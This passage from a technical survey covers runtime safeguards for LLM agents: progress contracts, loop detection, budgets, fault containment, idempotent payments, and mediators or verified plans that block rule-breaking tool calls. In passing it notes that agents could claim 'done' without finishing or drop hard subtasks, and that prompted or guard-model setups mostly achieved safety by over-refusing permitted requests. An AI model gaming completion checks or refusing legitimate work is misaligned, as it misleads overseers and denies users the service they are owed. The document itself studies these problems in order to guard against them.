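close(*t*, *q*) → ∃*s* ≤ *t*: done(*s*, *q*).

The parcel subtask might count as done only when the logistics service returns a carrier status for order 4471. A pending approval requires an answer from the policy service, which can be either an approval or a refusal. The provenance links in Paduraru and colleagues' step records can point from the closure to the result it relies on. Some subtasks become unnecessary, such as paying a refund after the claim turns out to be false. These need a separate "dropped" status with its own evidence, because otherwise the agent could drop any subtask it finds hard.

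A weak test for completion brings the problem back. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-writing system in which each sub-agent's contract includes a completion predicate, keywords for accepting or rejecting the result, and stages of verification. A keyword alone would prove little, because the model can write "done" without finishing the work. A passing test suite is much better evidence. Some subtasks, such as "judge whether the customer's story is plausible", may have no result that a program can check, in which case a model or a person has to judge whether the subtask is complete.

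An agent can also inflate the count at the start. If it splits the job into fifty trivial subtasks, the new-minimum rule gives it *w* × 51 steps, and each closure may have good evidence. The engineer should therefore limit the initial potential as well.

### Loops without an effective limit

Potentials and budgets help only where developers use them. Most agent frameworks, the software libraries for building agents, already let developers limit the number of turns or iterations, but developers sometimes omit the limit, disable it or put it in the wrong place.

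Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, published in July 2026, searched public code for the results. They call the failure an infinite agentic loop: a feedback path that can repeatedly trigger model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective stopping condition. Their program, IAL-Scan, reads the source code without running it:

1. It translates each project into a common description of its loops, model and tool calls, state updates, exits and limits. This is necessary because a framework may create a loop from a configuration setting, with no visible loop in the code.
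2. It connects these parts in a graph and looks for groups in which every part can reach every other, since these are the places where execution can repeat.
3. It keeps the cycles that an agent can actually enter and that reach something costly, such as a model call, or something that grows, such as the message history.
4. It identifies what decides whether the cycle continues, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

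The last check matters most. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit, because the model may never produce that output. A limit on an inner loop does not count if an outer loop can restart it. One confirmed case is a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returns an empty answer, the code adds a message asking for a real one and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of retries.

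The scan covered 6,549 Python repositories and produced 340 candidates, which a language model (GPT-5.5) narrowed to 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68 in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms all had a limit that the program did not detect. Retries without a limit were the most common pattern (17 cases), followed by tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14).

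Precision doesn't measure how many loops the scan missed. Hou and colleagues found seven of these by checking alerts from two other methods, but nobody reviewed all the repositories by hand. The filter is also unstable. Two repeat runs on the same candidates kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases. "Confirmed" means that reviewers found no effective limit in the code, not that they saw an agent run forever. The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total. This figure excludes agents that stay within a limit but make no progress, because such behaviour can't be detected from source code alone. Detecting it requires a check on the run itself, such as the potential.

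*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) describes agents in a typed lambda calculus, a minimal programming language designed for proofs about programs. The agent's loop carries a counter *n* that falls by 1 on each pass, and at 0 the loop returns whatever it has. Liu proves that such a loop ends after at most *n* passes if every model call and tool call returns. Each call therefore needs a timeout, because one tool that hangs can hold up an agent indefinitely, even if the agent has a 20-step limit.

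Liu then checked 835 agent configurations from GitHub. In 483 of them, the file defined no tool for ending the run:

| How the agent can stop | Configurations |
|---|---|
| No mechanism found | 88 |
| Only an iteration limit, which cuts the run off | 95 |
| The framework's own code ends the run | 300 |

The headline figure of 94.1% "structurally incomplete" configurations also counts files that lack a prompt or a model, which the accompanying code often supplies, so it is not a rate of non-termination. Liu checked a sample of 50 errors of all kinds by hand and found that 23 concerned something defined elsewhere. Liu estimates that less than 5% of the 88 files are false alarms. But Hou and colleagues read the code, accounted for the frameworks' defaults and reviewed every reported case, so their 0.7% is still not comparable with Liu's 10.5% (the 88 files).

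### Budgets for steps, tokens, money and time

A budget is the simplest way to make an agent stop. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, January 2026) opens with an incident from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. The paper's contract specifies the inputs, outputs and permitted skills, along with resource limits, a maximum duration, success criteria and conditions for ending the run. An active contract ends when the agent meets the criteria, exhausts a resource or runs out of time, or when somebody cancels the job.

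The common budgets differ in when a checker knows how much the agent has used. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by them.)

| Budget | When the amount is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Before each step | One step can be far more expensive than another |
| Tokens | After the model call returns | A single call can exceed the whole budget |
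| Money | As an estimate before the call, as a reported charge after it | The estimate may leave out some charges |
| Time | At any moment | Waiting for a person uses it up |

In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) avoids most overruns by reserving a cautious estimate of each call's cost beforehand and refusing the call if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget. However, its default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. It also can't guarantee that reasoning models stay within budget, because providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit does not cover.

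Liu derives a maximum cost from the step limit by multiplying the number of passes by the price of the most expensive call. For 20 passes at one cent each, the maximum is 20 cents. But each pass contains a model call and then a tool call, and in his own validation Liu doubles the number of calls. The price per call must also allow for the message history, which tends to grow with every pass.

A step budget guarantees that an agent stops because the number of steps left is a ranking function. This number falls by 1 at every step, whatever the agent does, so it doesn't measure progress. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) explicitly distinguishes stopping from progress for agents that revise a draft over several rounds. A limit on rounds guarantees that the loop halts for any sequence of drafts. The paper withdraws an earlier claim that the drafts provably converge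 and leaves a weaker version as a conjecture.

A token budget cannot guarantee even that an agent stops unless every pass through the loop calls the model. A tool that keeps retrying an unavailable service inside its own code uses no tokens, so the budget never stops it.

Ye and Tan tested their contracts on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. The contract limited the pair to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, compared with six rounds and no token limit without it. Average token use fell by 90% under the contract, from 34,606 to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference of five problems, which was not statistically significant in a sample of this size. This is weak evidence that the contract does not reduce quality. The token limit probably explains little of the reduction in token use, since the average run used only 7% of it.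 The agents under contract were also allowed fewer rounds and saw messages about their remaining budget, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

A budget can also run out partway through a task. If the helpdesk agent reaches its limit just after paying a refund, the customer gets no confirmation, which breaks the contract that requires one. A shop can reduce this risk by reserving the last few steps for finishing work in progress. The progress contract also helps, because it can flag a stuck agent long before the budget runs out.

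### Budgets that agents share

If an agent could give each agent it delegates to a fresh budget, the limit on the first agent would do little to restrict total resource use. A conservation rule prevents this by requiring that what an agent uses itself, plus the budgets it gives to others, fit within its own budget. Talluri and colleagues apply this rule to six quantities at once: iterations, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. If every agent in the delegation tree follows the rule, the total can't exceed the first agent's budget. Retries come out of the same budget, so repeating a failed task doesn't create new resources.

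| | Iterations | Tool calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent's budget | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| Sum given to three workers | 30 | 100 | 160,000 | 210 | 5 | 2 |

In this example from the paper, the workers receive all the iterations, tool calls and retries, so the plan satisfies the rule only if the coordinating agent uses none.

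Talluri and colleagues check that the budgets add up before the first model call, so a plan that allocates too much never starts. Ye and Tan also enforce limits during the run and return unused budget to a common pool, where slower workers can draw on it. Limits during the run are still needed after the early check because Talluri and colleagues' proof assumes that every tool call uses a fixed, known amount of budget and that each agent stays within its own budget. The 56,000-token run shows how a single agent can exceed its budget.

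Agents that work in parallel can also overspend through a race between check and use, when two workers read the same remaining balance before either has deducted its cost. Khan collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from public reports on 21 agent frameworks, which shows that overruns recur but not how common they are. Eleven of the overruns involved this race. When Khan reproduced it with an unprotected counter, the agents overspent in all 30 trials. They never overspent with a properly locked counter or with Khan's own Rust library. The library also prevents code that spends the same budget twice from compiling, so the protection doesn't depend on a programmer remembering the lock.

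## Containment of failures

An agent can stay within its budget and still do damage if it responds badly when a tool fails. A fault is an event, such as a timeout or an out-of-date answer, that makes a tool, document search, memory or message behave differently from what the agent expects. A contract on the agent cannot prevent faults, but it can limit how long they go unnoticed and unanswered.

Paduraru and colleagues set this limit with three predicates. Let fault(*t*) be true if a fault occurs at step *t*, detect(*t*) if the system recognises a fault at that step and records it in the trace, and mitigate(*t*) if the system takes a corrective action. For every *t*:

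fault(*t*) → ∃*t*′ ∈ [*t*, *t* + *w*]: (detect(*t*′) ∧ ∃*t*″ ∈ [*t*′, *t*′ + *w*′]: mitigate(*t*″)).

Detection must come within *w* steps of the fault, and mitigation within *w*′ steps of the detection. Mitigation can mean retrying after a pause, switching to another service, replanning, asking for clarification or escalating. The final response must also satisfy every contract that applies to it, including the trace contracts.

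### A refund that times out after the money has left

Suppose the carrier has lost order 4471 and the policy service has approved a refund of 80 euros. The agent calls the refund tool at step 4 and the payment service issues the refund, but the network drops the response, so the agent cannot tell whether its request ever arrived.

| Step | The agent asks first | The agent retries at once |
|---|---|---|
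| 4 | 80 euros leave the account; the call times out | 80 euros leave the account; the call times out |
| 5 | The software logs the timeout | The software logs the timeout |
| 6 | The agent queries the refunds on order 4471 and finds 80 euros paid | The agent repeats the request; another 80 euros leave and the service confirms |
| 7 | The agent confirms the refund by email | The agent confirms the refund by email |
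| 8 | The agent ends the run | The agent ends the run |

With *w* = *w*′ = 2, both runs satisfy the formula, although the second one paid the customer twice. The other contracts may not catch this either. The Dogwood rule shown earlier allows one refund per approval, but it counts completed refunds, and the trace contains no confirmation of the payment at step 4. A rule that counts requests would block the second payment, but it would also block the retry when the first request really was lost.

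### Where the formula is too lenient

The double payment passes because the formula accepts any retry as mitigation, whether or not it solves the problem, so a retry that times out again would also count. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) sort errors by what the agent should do next. If a server is briefly unavailable, repeating the call may work. If the error names a wrong value, the agent has to correct the call, and if the service refuses permission, the agent should stop and tell the user. They warn that even when an error is temporary, a timeout alone does not show that a call with side effects failed to take effect.

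The formula also doesn't tie a detection to a particular fault. Suppose the lookup at step 2 returns a week-old status of "lost" from a cache. The carrier has since delivered the parcel, but nobody notices the error. The payment then times out at step 4, and the software logs the timeout at step 5. With *w* = 3, this log entry falls within the detection window of both faults, and the query at step 6 counts as mitigation for both. The run passes, although the agent refunded a parcel the customer has received.

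Detecting the right fault too late may not help. If the agent had noticed the stale status only at step 5, the formula would again hold, even though the 80 euros had already left at step 4.

### A stricter contract

A stronger version can close these gaps. It is not part of Paduraru and colleagues' framework, and both the contract and the argument for it are worked out here. Give each fault an identifier *f*, and let detect(*t*, *f*) mean that the system recognises that particular fault at step *t*. Let resolve(*t*, *f*) mean that step *t* settles the matter with evidence, for example because a query returned a definite answer or a clerk took over the case. Let depends(*s*, *f*) mean that step *s* has a side effect and relies on the result that the fault affected. For all *t* and *f*:

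fault(*t*, *f*) → ∃*t*′ ∈ [*t*, *t* + *w*] ∃*t*″ ∈ [*t*′, *t*′ + *w*′]: detect(*t*′, *f*) ∧ resolve(*t*″, *f*) ∧ ¬∃*s*: *t* < *s* < *t*″ ∧ depends(*s*, *f*).

The run that asks first still passes. The run that retries at once fails because the confirmation at step 6 is for the second payment, and it is still unknown whether the first went through. The run with the stale status fails at step 4, where the agent makes a payment based on the faulty lookup.

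The difficult predicate is depends(*s*, *f*). A language model reads its whole context, so any later step might rely on the faulty result. The provenance links in the step records cover only the connections the software can trace. The shop could treat every payment on the same order as dependent and still allow an email telling the customer about a delay. This rule would stop some harmless payments and miss some harmful steps elsewhere.

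During a live run, a mediator can enforce the ban on dependent side effects only once something has detected the fault. Until then, the shop has to rely on the checks it makes before each payment.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Paduraru and colleagues apply their contract to injected or observed faults. In a test, the tester injects the fault and knows its step and type, so the checker can tell whether the agent missed it. In live use, nothing in the trace shows that a carrier status is stale, so the checker has no fault to evaluate and the contract passes vacuously.

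Moreover, in live use the shop observes only faults that something has already detected. The detection half of the contract therefore holds almost automatically, and live use really tests only the mitigation half. The shop can find some missed faults later, for instance by comparing its traces with the bank statement every night. But it can't know how many faults remain undiscovered, so it can't calculate what share it contained.

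### Injecting faults and counting the contained ones

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how a system responds. Paduraru and colleagues inject faults at tools, retrieval (the search for documents that the model will read) and shared memory. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues inject them into the messages between agents.

| Where | Faults to inject | Example at the helpdesk |
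|---|---|---|
| Tools | timeouts, partial answers, corrupted or stale data, changed fields | The carrier's status is a week old |
| Retrieval | reordered search results | An old refund policy appears first |
| Memory | inserted or reordered notes, colliding writes | A note on another order overwrites the approval for 4471 |
| Agent messages | lost, late, incomplete, corrupted or outdated messages | A refund request reaches the payments agent without the carrier's status |

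The containment rate is the share of injected faults that the system handles properly:

containment rate = (faults that satisfy the containment contract and the final contracts) / (faults injected).

The containment rate depends on the mix of faults. Suppose an agent contains 90% of timeouts and 30% of stale answers. A test with 90 timeouts and 10 stale answers gives a rate of 84%, and a test with 50 of each gives 60%. A single rate means little without a breakdown by fault type. Paduraru and colleagues list this breakdown as an option.

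The denominator also needs care, because a planned fault may never happen. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 runs with a fault in their main experiment, but excluded 318 that ended before the point of injection. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), no fault took effect in 55 of 450 runs with injection switched on. In 17 of the 55, the agent gave a plausible answer without calling any tool. Excluding the 55 runs raised the measured loss in task completion from 60% to 67%.

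*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gives an early figure close to a containment rate, though the models it tested are now old. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and one that also reflected on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. With so few faults, the difference may be due to chance.

Paduraru and colleagues also propose reporting residual harm, which they define as a breach of a policy-relevant contract in the final response after a fault. This measure would miss the double refund because the confirmation email is harmless. To detect it, the tester has to count the payments at the payment service.

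### Loud faults and silent ones

A loud fault produces a visible sign, such as an error message or a timeout, while a silent fault produces a normal-looking result with wrong, stale or missing content. Software can detect most loud faults without understanding the task, but detecting a silent one usually requires judging whether the content makes sense.

Iannillo and colleagues estimated how common each kind is among reported problems with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for linking agents to tools. They had a language model classify 57,240 discussions from public code repositories. Of the failures they turned into test faults, 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were wrong or malformed content, and 9.7% were delays or missing answers. Silent faults probably make up more than 19.1% of actual failures, since people can report only what they notice.

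They then built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and injects faults in these proportions. The experiment covered 1,350 runs across 25 tasks, three agent frameworks, and models of 20 and 120 billion parameters. Under faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, although more than 90% of the runs still finished. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage.

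This loss of quality can occur even when an agent contains the fault. Of the injected faults, 91.3% were permanent and recurred on every matching call until someone repaired the tool. An agent that honestly reports a broken tool has contained the fault, but will probably still get a low task-completion score from the language model used as the judge.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) more directly scores the agent's response to the fault. Its program records a run with working tools, then repeats it with one tool response changed. For a timeout, the agent passes if it acknowledges the problem and does not invent a result. For stale data, it passes if it says the information may be out of date. The paper tests five agent configurations on 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve fault types. The best configuration passed 105 and the weakest 77.

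| Group of faults | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Timeouts, errors, refused permissions, changed fields | 92% |
| Stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data | 48% |
| Malicious content in tool outputs | 92% |

In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agents presented it as current, even though the tool's output included the year. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and call the finding a hypothesis, but the gap is large and appears for every agent.

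Adding automatic retries to the weakest agent raised its passes from 3 to 10 out of 10 on both timeouts and refused permissions. On stale data, which produces no error to trigger a retry, it passed 4 scenarios without retries and 3 with them. Retries apparently worked on refused permissions because the injected refusal affected only one call. A real refusal would normally recur, as would most of the faults that Iannillo and colleagues collected, so these gains probably overstate what retries achieve in practice.

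Giving the model clearer information about an error has a similar limit. Woo and colleagues repeated the error in a new user message and added a sentence on what to do next. This raised success on explicit errors in the ToolMaze benchmark by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. They found no measurable gain on a set of 24 tasks that included silent corruption, though a set that small could miss a modest effect.

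### Incomplete messages between agents

Silent faults can also arise between agents, because a message in ordinary language can lose an important fact and still be readable. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 tasks with three arrangements of agents and three models, and injected one fault into each affected run. Of the 15,882 runs in which the fault took effect, 80.2% failed. On some tasks, a run counted as failed if it lacked the required evidence, even if its answer was right, so the 80.2% may include correct answers.

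Detection records were complete for 8,335 of the failures. Of these, 20.7% were silent, meaning the run continued without any immediate sign of trouble and failed later. The silent share was 76.2% when three fields were missing from a message and 26.3% when the message's content was corrupted. It was zero when evidence for a later agent was lost entirely or missed its deadline.

One of the three arrangements sent evidence to the deciding agent by a second, direct route. Its success rate under faults was 53.0%, compared with about 3% for the other two. Most of this advantage follows from the design of the test, because the second route carried a copy of the evidence that the fault had not affected. When the fault occurred before the routes split, the advantage almost disappeared.

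The second route could also hide a fault. In a smaller test, every faulted run with two routes reached the right result, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence. These runs fail the containment contract because nobody detected the fault, but they would pass any test that checks only the outcome.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a repair in which the system checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if not. When there was a single route and the fault affected only the first delivery, this repair and other protections raised success from 0 to 18 of 18 runs. When the fault also affected the repeat deliveries, none of the 18 runs succeeded. The helpdesk agent would make the same mistake if it asked the same outdated cache about the parcel again. To recover, it needs a source that the fault has not reached, such as the carrier's own system.

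### Preventing a second payment

The standard protection for the timed-out refund is idempotency, which means that repeating an operation has no further effect. The software attaches to the request an idempotency key that identifies the intended refund. The payment service stores the key, and if it receives the same key again, it returns the original result without issuing a second refund. A retry with the same key is therefore safe, and the stricter containment contract should not count it as a dependent side effect.

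The key must stay the same across retries of one refund and differ between refunds. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute it from the agent, the type of action, its content and a time interval. This seems risky for payments. If the interval ends between the timeout and the retry, the retry gets a new key and the service may pay again. Two separate refunds of the same amount on one order could also share a key if they fall within one interval. An identifier that the software assigns once to each intended refund avoids both problems.

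Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured how much such protections achieve. He collected 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases and replayed them under ten kinds of fault, including crashes, lost responses and repeated requests. No model took part in the trials, so differences in the results come from the surrounding software. Each of two computers ran 7,513 trials, and a separate record at the target system showed what had actually happened.

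The full configuration had four main protections against these faults:

- It checked authorisation before sending an action.
- It wrote the intended action to a ledger, a permanent record, before sending it.
- It attached an idempotency key, which the target honoured.
- After a crash, it asked the target whether the action had taken effect (reconciliation).

In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full configuration never repeated an action, whereas each of three simpler ones did so in 117. In another 100 trials with lost or delayed responses, as in the refund example, the full configuration again never repeated an action, and each simpler one did so in 66. The simpler configurations repeated every added alert and every ticket update. They never repeated a change that required the case to be in a certain state, because the first request had already changed the state. The guarded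 database command shown earlier, which pays only if "refunded" is false, works the same way.

When Xu switched off reconciliation but kept the ledger and the keys, the system repeated no actions. But in all 100 trials with a crash after the action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. An agent using such a system cannot truthfully tell a customer whether a refund went through. Preventing duplicates and finding out what happened are therefore separate tasks, and containment requires both.

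Removing the ledger and related functions reduced successful recoveries from 300 out of 300 to 200 out of 300. Xu removed several functions together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The simpler configurations had no way to recover, which makes some of the comparisons one-sided. All the trials reuse the same 24 cases with one implementation and a local test target, so they are better evidence that the mechanism works than of any particular rate.

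The full configuration handled about 42 operations per second on the Linux machine, compared with 319 for the simplest. When Xu made the system fail to save its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it does not mark an action as complete without a saved record. For a helpdesk, this is a more serious problem than the lower speed. A shop would have to decide in advance whether its agent should stop when this happens or carry on without the record.

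### Checking the result before retrying

Reconciliation requires a way to find out what happened. Mansoor and colleagues describe a postcondition check, a read-only test of whether the action produced its intended result. They need it because many tool calls are non-atomic, meaning that the response does not reliably show what changed. A call may time out after taking effect, take effect only in part, make a change that is not yet visible, or fail because someone else changed the data first.

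After an unclear response, the check has three possible answers:

- True: the result is there, so the agent does not retry.
- False: the result is missing, so the agent retries with the same key.
- Unknown: the evidence is inconclusive, so the agent waits and checks again.

The check needs an "unknown" outcome because a database may take a moment to show a new refund. If the agent finds no refund on order 4471 one second after the timeout, the refund may still have gone through. The shop should treat a missing refund as "unknown" until the longest plausible delay has passed. The check must also cover the whole result, because testing only whether an invoice row exists would accept a row that lacks its amount.

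Mansoor and colleagues tested the method in a simulator with one small model and two tasks: activating a customer account and recording an invoice. The baseline agent had instructions to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Each figure below comes from 25 runs.

| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicates, baseline | Runs with duplicates, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
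| Activate a customer | low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate a customer | medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate a customer | high | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | low | 32% | 0% |
| Record an invoice | medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record an invoice | high | 76% | 20% |

Task success on the customer task at the high fault level rose from 64% to 100%, while on the invoice task it was at least 96% throughout. The customer task requires exactly one welcome message, yet a fifth of the successful runs at the high level contained a duplicate action, so some duplicates apparently don't count as failures. The text describes all six reductions in duplicates as significant, but the *p*-values in its table are slightly above 0.05 for the customer task at the low and medium levels. The baseline agent was also instructed to behave badly, so a sensible agent would probably gain less.

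A separate test on the customer task suggests that the gain comes from the checks and not from the retries:

| Method | Task success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if the result is missing | about 72% | about 28% |

The simulator may favour the method that never retries, because most of the simulated faults leave the action at least partly done. If more requests got lost before reaching the service, never retrying would leave more customers without a refund.

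The printed algorithm reports "failure" if the last check still returns "unknown". The agent could then tell the customer that the refund wasn't sent when it was. A safer rule is to record the result as "unknown", block further payments on the order, and pass the case to a clerk who can look at the bank account.

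## Stopping or changing an action at run time

Blocking further payments on an order whose refund is in doubt requires a component that can stop a call before it reaches the payment service. That component is the mediator between the agent and its tools.

### One refund through the mediator

Suppose the shop has three contracts: no refund exceeds 200 euros, a session contains at most one refund, and no refund comes before an approval from the policy service. The agent has read the email about order 4471 and proposes a refund of 80 euros. ContrAgent, the framework of Xiao and colleagues, would process the proposal like this:

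1. It reads the session's state, which holds the events so far, stored facts and counters. The state shows no refund and no approval.
2. It adds the refund to the trace provisionally, which raises the refund counter from 0 to 1.
3. It evaluates the predicates on the provisional step and advances every contract. The amount and the count are within their limits, but the approval rule becomes permanently violated.
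4. It removes the refund from the trace and restores the counter.
5. It carries out the response attached to the violated contract.

Without the rollback in step 4, the approval rule would stay violated and the counter would stay at 1, so the mediator would keep rejecting refunds even after an approval arrived.

The default response is to block the call. A contract can also redirect the call to a safe alternative or send it to a person for approval. The agent receives a message with the contract's name, a short reason and, where possible, the next step. Here the next step is to query the policy service. The agent does so, obtains an approval and proposes the refund again. All three contracts now hold, so the mediator forwards the call.

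Rewriting a call needs more care than blocking it. The mediator should check the replacement against all the contracts, because it is a new call, and must tell the agent what ran. If the mediator cut a 250-euro refund to 200 euros without telling the agent, the agent would confirm the wrong amount to the customer. The mediator should also repeat its checks after a clerk approves a call, since the order may have changed in the meantime.

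ContrAgent also checks each tool's result before the agent sees it and can withhold a result that violates an assumption about the environment. This could keep a malformed answer from the policy service out of the agent's context, but it can't undo what the tool has already done.

### What refusing a call can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) is the standard account of what a monitor can enforce by watching a program and stopping it. According to Ciliberto and colleagues' summary, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because every violation must be detectable from some prefix of the run.

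A monitor can enforce a rule at run time only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor can stop the step that would break it. "The payment service never pays one request twice" is a safety property, but a mediator on the agent's side can't enforce it because it detects the second payment only after the service has made it.

This method works well for authorisation and for verification before side effects. The mediator can check whether a refund is within the agent's capability set, or follows a valid approval, using only past events and the proposed call. If it refuses the call, the trace doesn't change and so still satisfies the contract. Progress and containment are harder to enforce because they require something to happen.

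| Condition | If the mediator refuses a call | If the mediator ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The contract holds | The contract holds |
| Verification before side effects | The contract holds | The contract holds |
| Progress | The work left stays the same | The contract holds, but the job stays undone |
| Containment | Further damage may stop, but the fault remains | The contract fails if nobody has dealt with the fault |

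The progress contract always allows the run to end, so a mediator can enforce it by halting a stuck agent, though the customer still gets no answer. Halting can breach the containment contract, however, because if the run ends when the refund has timed out, no mitigation can follow. The mediator should therefore pass the case to a clerk before ending the run, since escalation counts as mitigation.

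ContrAgent can press an agent to act in two ways. If a contract requires a certain call as the next action, the mediator prompts the agent to make that call and rejects any other. If the contract sets no deadline, as with "a confirmation eventually follows each refund", the mediator reminds the agent of the unmet duty when the session is about to end. In either case, the contract fails if the agent still doesn't act. For simple duties, the shop's own software could act instead, for example by sending the confirmation from a template.

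### Contracts compared with prompts and a model as guard

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with explicit operating procedures. Each task has a set of constraints, an initial database and a label for whether the procedure permits the customer's request. Success is the share of permitted requests that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden requests that do not go through.

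The experiment used the model gemini-2.5-flash on seven domains with 40 tasks each and compared four conditions. The unguarded agent did not receive the procedure, and the prompted agent had it in its instructions. In the third condition, a second language model judged every call against the procedure. In the fourth, ContrAgent enforced contracts compiled from the procedure. Each cell below gives success and then safety in percent, averaged over three trials.

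| Domain | Contracts | Unguarded | Prompted | Model as guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 70 / 100 | 70 / 65 | 58 / 100 | 42 / 100 |
| Vehicle licensing | 100 / 100 | 100 / 60 | 72 / 98 | 20 / 100 |
| Healthcare | 83 / 100 | 90 / 48 | 52 / 95 | 20 / 100 |
| Hotel | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 30 / 98 | 15 / 100 |
| Library | 80 / 100 | 80 / 25 | 48 / 95 | 22 / 98 |
| University | 100 / 83 | 100 / 8 | 92 / 82 | 33 / 88 |
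| Online market | 100 / 100 | 100 / 20 | 92 / 90 | 15 / 98 |
| Mean | 90 / 98 | 91 / 32 | 64 / 94 | 24 / 98 |

The prompt and the guard model made the agent safe mainly by making it refuse too much. The contracts made the agent as safe as the guard model did and lowered its success rate by about one point. The 32% figure for the unguarded agent needs some caution, because that agent never saw the rules, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents disobey rules they know.

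According to Xiao and colleagues, neither of the contracts' two shortfalls came from a wrong verdict. In healthcare, the agent received the message about the block and could have tried again, but didn't. In the university domain, the agent made a permitted change that the benchmark's scoring could not distinguish from the forbidden one.

The length of the procedure makes a large difference. On tasks with one or two constraints, prompting was as safe as contracts (100%) and completed more of the permitted requests (87% against 78%). A prompt may therefore be enough for a very short policy, if the model follows it. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent scored 84% on safety and completed only 18% of permitted requests, while the agent under contracts scored 100% on both.

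With a weaker model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the prompted agent's safety fell from 94% to 45%. Safety under contracts stayed at 98% because the checker's verdict does not depend on the model. Success under contracts fell from 90% to 68% because the agent still has to do the work.

The unguarded agent took a median of 1.96 seconds per task. Contracts added 0.135 seconds, the prompt 0.905 and the guard model 1.34. A check took 0.16 milliseconds per call in the AgentDojo replay described earlier, so most of the 0.135 seconds probably came from extra model calls after a block.

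Two of the three authors behind these results, Xiao and Liu, are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, the company behind the open-source runtime from which ContrAgent derives, so the team has an interest in the product. The benchmark also provides its procedures as trees of conditions, which are easier to compile into contracts than a shop's policy in ordinary prose. In a replay of recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, the same contracts flagged only about 75% of the runs, because no contract covered the rest.

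### Checking a plan before the first call

The healthcare result shows a general weakness of blocking, which prevents a violation but doesn't complete the task. By the time a call is blocked, earlier calls may also have ruled out the correct way to do the task. Soteria, from He and colleagues, addresses this by having the agent write a plan, which a program verifies before any tool runs.

A plan consists of states connected by tool calls, with conditions that decide which way to go. Adapted from their airline example to the helpdesk, a plan might look like this:

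| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Look up the order | Ask, if the status is "lost"; Deny, if it is "delivered" |
| Ask | Query the policy service | Refund, if approved; Deny, if refused |
| Refund | Refund the order | Confirm |
| Confirm | Email the customer | Done |

The verifier, which uses an automated proof tool called Dafny, checks three things:

- Every call meets the precondition of its tool.
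- The plan can't get stuck. The plan above fails this check, because a parcel with the status "in transit" has no next state.
- Every path through the plan obeys every policy rule. If the plan went straight from Start to Refund, it would fail here.

After a failed check, the planner receives a diagnosis and can revise the plan, with up to eight retries in the main experiment. If none of its plans passes every check, the agent continues with the best partly verified one. Verification also covers duties that a monitor cannot enforce by refusing calls. For example, a rule that a confirmation must follow each refund holds only if every path through Refund also passes through Confirm. Soteria rejects plans with loops, so the agent can't loop forever if it follows the plan and every call returns.

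The agent can still depart from a verified plan, so Soteria checks each call again at run time and blocks it if it would break a rule. By default, the plan is only a guide, and the agent may make other harmless calls, such as looking up a second order the customer mentions. After a block, the plan shows the agent which steps remain. A strict mode allows only the calls in the plan.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for an online shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. No run broke a formal rule. The share of tasks completed without a violation was on average 1.7 times that of the best alternative. With Claude Opus 4.6 on the shop's tasks, it rose from 46.5% to 90.4%, partly because the plan specified when the agent should act. Without a guard or a plan, the same model made the required change in only 57%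 of the tasks that needed one, and it handed 23 tasks to a person.

The absence of violations is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment counts violations of the same rules that Soteria enforces. He and colleagues also corrected some of these rules and added missing ones while they audited the results. Their test of the separate components, on the airline's 50 tasks, indicates where the effect comes from:

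| Configuration | Success and violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Success and violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44%, 13 | 32%, 27 |
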